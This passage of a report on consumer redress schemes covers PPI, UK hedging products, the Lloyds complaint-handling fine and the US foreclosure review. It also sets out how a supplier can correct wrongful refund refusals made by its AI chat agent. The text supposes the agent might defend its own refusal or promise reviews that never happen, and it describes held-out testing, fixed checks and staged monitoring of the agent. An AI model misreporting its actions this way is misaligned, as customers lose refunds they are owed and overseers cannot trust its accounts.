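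Complaints rose from 3.7 million in the first ten months of the campaign to 8.9 million in the last 14 months, including 1.4 million in the final month. Right up to the deadline, firms let people ask whether they had ever held a policy, and turned the enquiry into a complaint if they found one. Firms had converted more than a million enquiries by the time of the final report.

The deadline clearly prompted people to act, but many still missed it. MPA, a mortgage industry magazine, reports that firms received about 50,000 more complaints in the three months after it, and that by November only 3,000 of these had been found to have exceptional reasons for being late. The rush also caused long delays. Firms have eight weeks to answer a complaint, but 93% of the PPI complaints they closed in the second half of 2020 had taken longer, according to FCA figures.

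Nobody knows the uptake. If each complaint had concerned a different policy, about half of the 64 million policies would have led to no complaint. The real share without a complaint was probably higher, because many people complained about policies they had never had. But some policies were properly sold, so this share does not show how many people missed out. Which?, a consumer organisation, said after the deadline that the number who missed out would never be known.

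People who complain are not typical of all customers, so the high success rate of complaints was weak evidence for consumer groups' conclusion that most sales had been unfair. Reviewers could have learned more from a random sample of sales to people who had never complained, at least for the years with good records.

### Tracing customers and paying them

The supplier already knows whom it owes, so it doesn't need to wait for complaints. Suppose it has bank details for 12,000 of the 15,000 customers, and 2% of the payments fail because the account has closed. It will have paid 11,760 people without asking them for anything. To reach 95% of the whole group, it has to pay 2,490 of the other 3,240.

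Many of these will be former customers. ASIC suggests looking for them in the records of other parts of the business, buying contact data and, when larger sums are owed, hiring tracing specialists. The supplier might find a newer address on the final bill, or find that the customer has since joined another of its brands. It should try more than one channel, because a customer who has moved house may still use the same email address or telephone number.

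ASIC regards cheques as a last resort for people who have not asked for one. A firm that sends cheques should check how many people cash them, and remind those who haven't that they can give bank details instead. If a customer has died, the money normally goes to the estate. If a customer is bankrupt, the firm should generally pay them directly, though they may need advice on whether they can keep the money.

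Automatic payment is not always safe. A refund to an old joint account might go to a former partner, and a letter to a shared address could endanger someone who has left an abusive relationship. Before it pays, the supplier should check its notes for separations and safety concerns, and phone any customers affected on a number it knows to be safe.

### Letters people will read and believe

In *Making it right*, ASIC recommends letters of less than a page, in plain language, with the most important information first. The supplier might write:

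> We have paid £194.40 into your bank account ending 4821. On 12 June last year, we refused your refund because you had missed two payments. We should have refused it only if you had missed three or more. This was our mistake. The payment is your £180 refund plus £14.40 in interest. You don't need to do anything. If you think the amount is wrong, you can call the number on your bill and ask for the refunds review team.

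Customers without working bank details will have to reply. ASIC warns firms not to assume that a customer who stays silent doesn't want the money, so the supplier should plan reminders from the start. It should also test its letters on a mixed group of customers. Suppose it sends one version to 200 people and gets 80 replies, then sends a shorter version to another 200 and gets 104. That gap of 12 percentage points is probably not due to chance. If it holds for the other 2,840 people, the shorter letter will get roughly 340 more replies from them.

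An unexpected letter about money can look like a scam. The supplier should put the same information on its website so customers can check that the letter is genuine. It should never ask for a password or card number. If somebody gives new bank details, the supplier can check that the account is in the customer's name and whether several customers have given the same account.

Stricter identity checks can do more harm than good. If the supplier asked all 3,240 people for a copy of their passport and 10% gave up, 324 customers would lose £58,320 between them. If fraudsters would otherwise have taken 0.5% of the payments, the check would save only about £2,900. The supplier could reserve passport checks for unusually large refunds and suspicious replies.

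### Hardship and extra help

People in financial difficulty should come first. The supplier can make the automatic payments almost at once, but tracing takes staff time, so staff should start by tracing customers who have prepayment meters or whose debts have gone to a collector. If they start with the easiest cases, progress will look faster while the people who most need the money wait. ASIC expects firms to look for signs of hardship themselves, because many people won't use the word "hardship".

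For the PPI campaign, the FCA planned a telephone helpline whose staff would call vulnerable people back after 48 hours to see if they needed more help. It offered material in braille and in other languages, added money for face-to-face support and got 19 organisations, including Age UK and Shelter, to agree in principle to pass on its messages. The supplier could work with local debt advisers, who may already know some of its missing customers. It should also make it easy for a relative or adviser to act for a customer.

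### Small sums and unclaimed money

The cost of tracing somebody can exceed the refund. Under ASIC's guide, a firm must pay any amount, however small, to current and former customers whose current payment details it has. If it lacks those details for a former customer and owes them $5 or less, including interest, it can give the money to a charity or not-for-profit organisation without searching for them. It has to make reasonable efforts to find everyone else, but can search harder for someone it owes $5,000 than for someone it owes $10.

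Small refunds can add up to a large sum. If a firm owes $4 each to 200,000 former customers it has no way to pay, the total is $800,000, so it matters that the money goes to charity rather than staying with the firm.

An Australian firm can pay larger sums that it can't deliver into a government scheme that holds unclaimed money for its owners. Some schemes have a minimum ($500 for bank deposits), so smaller amounts may go to charity instead. A firm that chooses charity should pay within 12 months of finishing the review, should not promote the payment as its own donation, and can't deduct its running costs. If the customer turns up later, the firm must still pay them.

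The supplier could keep unclaimed refunds in a separate account for several years, then give them to a charity that helps people with energy bills. It should publish how many people it hasn't found and how much it owes them, so outsiders can judge the uptake.

### What people give up by accepting

Some organisations pay only if the person agrees not to claim anything more, as Australia's income apportionment scheme requires. The arguments about this condition are clearest in the early offers that UK lenders may make to motor finance customers while the tribunal case continues.

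Wraight reports that these offers are "full and final". A customer who accepts keeps the money even if the tribunal later reduces what lenders owe, but can't ask for more if it raises the amount. The lender will normally treat any existing complaint as withdrawn. The customer can't take the offer to the ombudsman and may find it harder to go to court. The FCA expects lenders to explain all this and give customers at least a month to reply. Lenders must also tell customers that the offer at least matches the most they could get under the scheme, and that the FCA has not reviewed it.

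An early offer can make sense for somebody who needs money now. A person with £829 of credit card debt at 30% pays about £249 in interest over a year, so a modestly larger payment later might not be worth the wait. A survey for the FCA in June 2026 covered 590 customers who had complained or were considering it. Of these, 89% wanted the choice of an early offer, and 61% of those said they would accept one in line with the scheme. But these people already knew they might have a claim, and they answered five months before the FCA found errors in the data behind its formula.

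ASIC generally opposes such agreements in a review that the firm has started, partly because customers can't easily judge the offer. Some people also drop out when they have to sign and return a document, and not replying doesn't count as consent. If an agreement is unavoidable, it should cover only the failure in question and leave the customer free to discuss it with a regulator, lawyer or adviser.

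The supplier's best argument for asking customers to settle is that it needs certainty, and without it might offer less or wait for a court. This argument has no merit for the basic refund, but it has some when the amount is really in dispute. The supplier could therefore ask for a settlement when it negotiates a further sum, such as compensation for a lost home. It should then pay for the customer to get independent advice.

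### A way to dispute the result

A customer who disagrees with the result may reach the supplier's chat agent first. The agent might defend its own refusal, or promise a review that nobody carries out. The supplier needs a route that goes around the agent:

1. Every letter gives a telephone number and postal address that lead to trained staff. If somebody raises a dispute with the chat agent, it passes them on without discussing whether they are right.
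2. A person who worked on neither the original decision nor the review looks at the contract, the payment history and anything the customer sends. This person can change the result.
3. The supplier replies in writing by a fixed date, such as eight weeks after the complaint. It shows which payments it counted as missed and how it calculated any refund.
4. If the customer still disagrees, they can go to an outside ombudsman. The supplier agrees not to rely on time limits that expired before the customer knew about the mistake.

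Australian financial firms must offer a similar route, first through their own complaints staff and then through the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an outside body. Motor finance customers who get nothing can ask the Financial Ombudsman Service whether the lender followed the scheme's rules. Outside review can get many customers a better answer than the firm gave them. In the last quarter of 2016, the FCA reports, the ombudsman decided 44% of PPI cases in the customer's favour, though the FCA thought this figure made firms' current work look worse than it was, partly because of the Plevin judgment.

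The supplier should also write to the 45,000 customers whose refusals it has upheld. The motor finance rules exempt lenders from sending most letters of this kind, which saves money, but customers may never learn that a lender wrongly left them out. If the supplier is wrong about only 0.5% of these refusals, 225 people are affected. An email listing the payments the supplier counted as missed would cost little, and customers could check the list against their bank statements.

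A successful dispute may reveal a mistake that affects other customers. Suppose a customer proves that a payment made on a bank holiday reached the supplier the next day, and that the billing system wrongly recorded it as missed. The supplier should pay this customer, then search the other refusals for payments due on bank holidays and correct those, without waiting for more complaints.

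## Checking the people and systems that carry out the correction

The review that upheld the bank-holiday refusal repeated the agent's mistake, because both relied on the billing system. A correction can also go wrong because the supplier controls it. The supplier saves £180 whenever the reviewers uphold a refusal, and it pays them, decides which refusals they look at and holds the payment records.

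Uneven checking can bias the results even when everyone is honest. Suppose people had reviewed all 60,000 refusals by hand and wrongly decided 3% of the cases in each group, those owed a refund and those not. They would miss 450 of the 15,000 customers who were owed a refund and approve refunds for 1,350 who were not. A manager who wants to protect the supplier's money then checks every proposed refund but none of the upheld refusals. This removes the 1,350 wrongly approved refunds but leaves the 450 wrongly upheld refusals, so all the remaining errors favour the supplier.

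### Who can oversee a correction

An organisation can hire an outside firm to check its work, a regulator can appoint one, or a public body can investigate.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the organisation | The files and staff its contract covers | Very little, though it can refuse to approve the work | Depends on the organisation for its fees and perhaps for future work |
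| Firm appointed by a regulator | Whatever the regulator asks it to examine | Little by itself, but the regulator can use its own powers | The regulator may set the scope too narrowly |
| Public body, such as an auditor, ombudsman, parliamentary committee or court | Often the regulator's files as well as the organisation's | Varies: a committee can summon witnesses and a court can overturn an unlawful decision, while auditors and ombudsmen mostly recommend | Usually arrives late and seldom decides every case again |

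An outside reviewer without legal powers depends on people's cooperation. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned John Swift, a competition lawyer, to examine a redress scheme that it and its predecessor had supervised. Swift received more than a million documents. But according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Martin Wheatley, who had run both regulators during the scheme, would not take part, and Swift could not compel him. The committee's chair pointed out that Parliament could have summoned Wheatley.

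### The consultants in the US foreclosure review

US regulators ordered the mortgage servicers to hire consultants to look for the servicers' own errors. Many lawmakers objected that some of these firms had worked for the banks before, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Better Markets' *GAO* (2014). Maxine Waters, a senior member of Congress, said that using contractors paid by the servicers did not make the review more independent, and promised a bill to set standards for them. American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews* names Promontory Financial Group among the firms whose role critics questioned.

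A consultant that hopes for more work from a bank has a reason to find few errors, while one that charges for its time has a reason to keep looking. A longer search might help borrowers, but it slows the review and adds to its cost, which had already reached $1.7 billion.

It is hard to tell whether either motive affected the findings. Error rates differed widely between servicers, but a low rate could have resulted from either a careful servicer or a biased consultant.

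The evidence of inconsistency is much stronger, and American Banker reports that GAO blamed the regulators for most of it. On changes to loan terms alone, the Federal Reserve clarified its guidance three times and OCC answered frequently asked questions seven times. The regulators told GAO they had meant to refine the guidance as they learned, but GAO found they had no objective measures for comparing the consultants' methods. Paying the consultants from public funds would have removed one conflict of interest but would not have made their work more consistent.

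### Hedging products sold to small UK businesses

Between 2001 and 2011, UK banks sold small businesses contracts meant to protect them from rising interest rates. In a simple contract, a business with a £1 million loan might fix its rate at 5%. If rates rose to 7%, the bank would pay the business £20,000 a year. When rates fell to around 0.5% after the 2008 financial crisis, the business instead had to pay the bank about £45,000 a year and could face a very large fee for leaving early.

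In June 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, reached a voluntary agreement with the largest banks to review these sales. Nine banks eventually took part. In a pilot, the FSA checked 173 sales to customers who qualified for the scheme and found that over 90% had broken at least one FSA rule.

The banks reviewed nearly 31,000 sales. They excluded about 35% because they classed the customer as sophisticated, and about a tenth of the remaining customers opted out. Around 80% of the 18,000 or so sales left led to an offer of redress. By September 2016, customers had accepted about 95% of the offers, for a total of £2.2 billion, or roughly £160,000 each, according to the FCA's *Interest rate hedging products (IRHP)* (2016). The banks used more than 3,000 staff and spent about £920 million running the scheme, or 42p for each £1 of redress.

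An outside accountancy or law firm checked every case. The banks chose and paid these firms, subject to the regulator's approval, because the regulator could not yet appoint them itself. Each bank made the first decision, and the firm had to be satisfied that the decision followed the scheme's rules. The firm could block a decision but could not substitute its own, and customers had no independent appeal.

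Swift was confident that the reviewers were competent and independent, and they reported that each bank had treated its eligible customers fairly. But nobody had systematically compared one bank's results with another's. Swift made that comparison and found that some banks had cancelled contracts and refunded everything more often than others. The banks had different customers, so Swift could not tell whether they had also applied different standards.

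Swift recommended that independent reviewers should normally make the decisions in future schemes, because a bank that decides cases itself is judging its own conduct. The FCA (2021) rejected this because redress could be delayed if a reviewer had to decide every case instead of checking the process and a sample of results. That concern is fair for some schemes, but the reviewers in this one were already looking at every case. The FCA did accept that schemes should generally include an independent appeal.

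### The customers left out as sophisticated

The FSA first proposed a review covering every customer in its most protected class. Some of the banks wanted to limit it to less sophisticated customers, and Swift found that the FSA gave way within about 24 hours. Under the first version of the test, a business counted as sophisticated if it met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. A bank could also exclude a smaller business by showing that it had understood the product.

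In January 2013, after pressure from banks and the Treasury, the FSA tightened the test further. It applied the size limits to whole corporate groups, so a small subsidiary with no financial expertise could be left out because of its parent. It also excluded customers whose hedging contracts covered more than £10 million in total. At the time, the government owned large stakes in two of the banks. Swift nevertheless concluded, based partly on a minute that an FSA director wrote after meeting Treasury officials, that the FSA had made its own decision.

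The test excluded 10,577 sales. According to the High Court's *APPG v FCA* (2025), Swift called the original exclusion a serious regulatory error. The banks owed all these customers the same duties. The FSA had not justified treating them differently, consulted them, or worked out how many people the later changes would affect. A company's size is also a poor guide to whether anyone there understands derivatives. A bank could argue that a small customer was sophisticated, but a large customer had no way to show that it was unsophisticated.

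The FCA replied in December 2021 that the exclusion had been reasonable. It accepted that the FSA had kept poor records and had not been open enough, but said that many small businesses had been close to failing, that the FSA had limited proof of mis-selling, and that a forced scheme would have been slower and open to legal challenge. It also said there was no evidence that the banks would have agreed to cover everyone. Swift told the Treasury Committee that there could be no such evidence, because the FSA had never insisted that the banks cover everyone.

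The urgency is a good reason to deal with the smallest businesses first, but a weaker reason to leave out the others permanently. Swift suggested that the FSA could have used its powers to protect the most vulnerable customers while it pressed each bank for a full review, though nobody can know whether that would have worked.

The excluded customers could still complain to their bank or go to court, and their results differed greatly from those in the scheme:

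| Route | Cases | Share that led to an offer or payment | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme, for eligible customers | Over 18,000 sales | About 80% | £2.2 billion |
| Complaint to the bank, for excluded customers | 668 complaints | 11% | £20 million |
| Legal claim, for excluded customers | 193 claims | 63% | £278 million |

Some of this gap reflects real differences. The scheme used stricter sales standards than a court would and ignored time limits. Customers with large, strong claims are also the most likely to sue, and banks won 12 of the 14 cases that reached judgment. But no more than 15% of the excluded customers complained, so the right to complain was a poor substitute for a review.

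The FCA later estimated that between 11% and 33% of the excluded sales might have been mis-sold, with uncompensated losses of between £200 million and £3 billion. A random sample of 400 sales would have given the mis-sold share to within about five percentage points. Swift told MPs that sampling was the only way to find out what these customers had lost.

A group of MPs and peers challenged the FCA's decision not to seek more redress, but the High Court dismissed the claim in March 2025 (Fountain Court Chambers, *High Court dismisses the All Party Parliamentary Group's judicial review claim*, 2025). The APPG on Fair Business Banking's own account, *The FCA must make banks compensate victims of financial mis-selling*, says the judge found room for reasonable disagreement with Swift. The court had to decide whether the FCA's decision was irrational or unfair, not whether the FCA or Swift was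 right about the exclusion. Although the claim failed, it led the FCA to disclose nearly 2,000 more pages after the group applied to the court for documents.

### A second mistaken rule at Lloyds

Lloyds applied a mistaken rule to complaints about an earlier failure in its sales of payment protection insurance (PPI). In March 2012 the bank told its complaint handlers to assume that its PPI sales processes had been compliant and robust unless they heard otherwise, a rule it called the Overriding Principle. Lloyds already knew of failings in those processes but did not tell the handlers about them.

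Between March 2012 and May 2013, Lloyds assessed complaints about more than 2.3 million payment protection insurance (PPI) policies and rejected 37% of them. One customer, whom the FCA calls Ms B, said she had never agreed to have PPI on her credit card. The handler rang three times without reaching her and had not seen her credit agreement, but rejected the complaint, reasoning that under a robust process somebody would have explained the cover and obtained her consent. Another customer named two members of staff who he said had told him he could not have a loan without PPI. Lloyds told him it had fully investigated the sale, but there is no record that anyone looked into this allegation.

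The FSA began to investigate because the share of complaints that Lloyds upheld had fallen substantially between March and October 2012. In 2015 the FCA fined the bank £117 million, after a 30% discount for settling early, according to the FCA's *Lloyds Banking Group fined £117m for failing to handle PPI complaints fairly*. Lloyds agreed to review or automatically uphold about 1.2 million complaints and set aside £710 million for this. The FCA appointed an independent firm to oversee the work.

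The fine was small compared with the redress. Suppose a firm can pay £710 million now, or use an unfair rule and pay £827 million only if it is caught. On those figures, using the unfair rule is cheaper on average unless the chance of detection is above 86%. Nothing suggests that Lloyds made this calculation, but a regulator that relies on fines has to detect nearly every case or set the fines much higher.

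The supplier could easily create a similar rule by telling the staff who hear disputes that the billing system is accurate, or by putting the same sentence in an AI reviewer's prompt. Someone who did not write these instructions should compare them with the contract and the list of known faults before anybody uses them. The supplier should also track the share of disputes that customers win. If it hears 300 a month and the share falls from 30% to 20%, the drop is probably not due to chance. The cause may be innocent, such as customers with the clearest cases having come forward first, but somebody should read the rejected files to find out.

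### Controls the supplier can use

Every decision to leave people out of the review should be public. If the supplier excludes refusals on closed accounts, for example, it should publish the reason, who proposed it, how many people it affects and the most they could be owed in total, which would be about £378,000 for 2,100 people. It should check a random sample of the excluded cases before making the exclusion final, and let anyone excluded show that they belong in the review. The terms of the hedging scheme stayed secret until the Treasury Committee pressed for their release, so customers could not see the principles that decided their redress.

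The supplier should also send the same test files to every reviewer, including any outside firm or AI system, without saying which files are tests. Swift could not separate the banks' standards from their mix of customers, but differences on identical files can come only from the reviewers. If one reviewer gets 38 of 40 test files right and another gets 30, the gap is probably not due to chance. If all ten of the second reviewer's mistakes were refusals that should have been refunds, the supplier should recheck the refusals that reviewer has upheld.

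Test files cover only problems that somebody has thought of, so a second person should also decide a random share of ordinary files again without seeing the first answer. Suppose twenty reviewers are working on the refusals that lack full records, and the supplier has 50 of each reviewer's files decided again. Of these 1,000 files, only 20 (2%) are wrong. But 12 of the 20 are among the 100 files from customers who pay in cash, an error rate of 12%, compared with 0.9% for everyone else. The supplier should review all the cash customers' files again.

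The supplier should be more cautious about results for individual reviewers. Even if every reviewer has a true error rate of 2%, each has about an 8% chance of making three or more errors in 50 files, so one or two of the twenty will probably look bad by chance. The supplier should read more of those reviewers' files before retraining or replacing anyone.

Reviewers' pay should not depend on how many refusals they uphold or how much the supplier pays out. Fixed fees for each file encourage people to rush, so hourly pay is safer if somebody else controls the budget. The supplier's non-executive directors could choose the outside firm, with advice from a consumer group, and bar it from other work for the supplier for two years. Managers should not get a bonus for keeping redress low. Lloyds froze some senior executives' deferred bonus shares in February 2015, but only because of the FCA's investigation.

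One named director should be responsible for the whole correction and record the reasons for each important decision on the day it is made. When Swift asked former FSA staff why they had excluded sophisticated customers, nobody could explain it, and there was no record from the time. The FCA has since agreed to add to its senior staff's contracts a duty to cooperate with later reviews, even after they leave. The supplier could do the same, and include a similar duty in its contract with the agent's vendor.

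### When the supplier can say it has finished

Before closing the review, the supplier should have independent checkers decide a random sample of 300 closed cases again, using the contract and bank records. If they find no errors, the supplier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the closed cases are wrong.

The formula for detecting errors is (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the share of wrong cases and n is the number checked. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the formula simplifies to p ≈ 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. For 300 cases, the rule gives 1%, and the exact answer is 0.99%.

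The supplier should test each kind of case separately, because a mistake means something different in each. The last row assumes that the supplier sent 3,000 wrong entries to credit agencies.

| Closed cases | Number | What counts as an error | Upper limit if a random 300 contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld refusals with full records | 45,000 | The customer should have had a refund | About 450 people |
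| Wrong refusals with full records | 15,000 | The supplier set the redress at least £1 too low | About 150 people |
| Refusals without full records | 20,000 | The supplier left someone out or underpaid them under its published assumptions | About 200 people |
| Entries sent to credit agencies | 3,000 | The entry is still wrong | About 30 entries |

The first row matters most because the customers in it get nothing. If 450 of them are owed £180 each, the supplier still owes £81,000. Checking 1,500 files instead of 300 would lower the limit to about 90 people. At £20 a file, the extra checks would cost £24,000, which seems worth paying.

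The test is strict enough that a supplier with errors in 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with errors in 0.1% will still fail about a quarter of the time. If the check finds one error in 300 files, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and the supplier should find the cause, correct every case that shares it, and draw a new sample. If the supplier wants to allow itself two attempts, it should check 370 files each time to keep the overall chance of passing by luck with a 1% error rate below 5%.

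The sample can pass even when a small group has a serious problem, so the supplier should draw a separate sample of 300 files from any group that had a high error rate earlier in the review. The result also depends on how many errors the checkers miss. If they miss one in five, finding none in 300 files means only that the error rate is below about 1.25%. The supplier must not be able to replace checkers because it dislikes what they find.

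Accurate decisions are of little use to people who haven't been paid, so the supplier should also have paid at least 95% of the people it owes, put the money owed to the rest in a separate account, and answered every dispute more than eight weeks old. It should publish these figures with the test results.

### Before the agent refuses anyone again

Since the supplier found the mistake, its agent has been approving refunds while staff decide every case it would refuse. The supplier can let the agent issue refusals again before the last customer is paid, but only after finding out what caused the errors. None of the three cases above involved restarting an automated agent, so the conditions here are based on what went wrong at the supplier.

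A lawyer should first compare the agent's new instructions with the contract. The supplier then runs a copy of the agent on old requests with known answers, including late payments, disputed bills and payments due on bank holidays. The supplier runs each request several times because the agent's answers can vary. It keeps 1,000 of these requests away from the people who edit the instructions, who might otherwise adjust the wording until the agent passes those particular tests.

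Even if the agent passes these tests, the supplier should add a small fixed program that counts the missed payments before any refusal goes out, and sends the case to staff if there are fewer than three. In each month of the mistaken rule, about 3,000 customers with one or two missed payments asked for a refund and were wrongly refused. An agent that passed a test on 300 such requests could still have an error rate of nearly 1%, or about 30 wrong refusals a month. Whoever writes the program should work from the contract and the bank records, because a program based on the agent's prompt or the billing screen might repeat the fault it is meant to catch.

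The agent can then return in stages. In the first month it might issue 5% of refusals, or about 570, while staff decide the rest. Checkers decide 300 of these again without seeing the agent's answers. If they find no errors, the agent's share rises to 25% the next month and then to 100%. If they find an error, staff take over all refusals until someone has explained it. After any change of model, prompt or tool that could affect refunds, the agent is tested on old requests again.

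After that, the checkers continue to check 75 random refusals a week. If a new fault made 5% of refusals wrong, they would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal in the first week, whereas the original rule ran for seven months. They need the authority to stop the agent's refusals without first asking the managers whose costs would rise.
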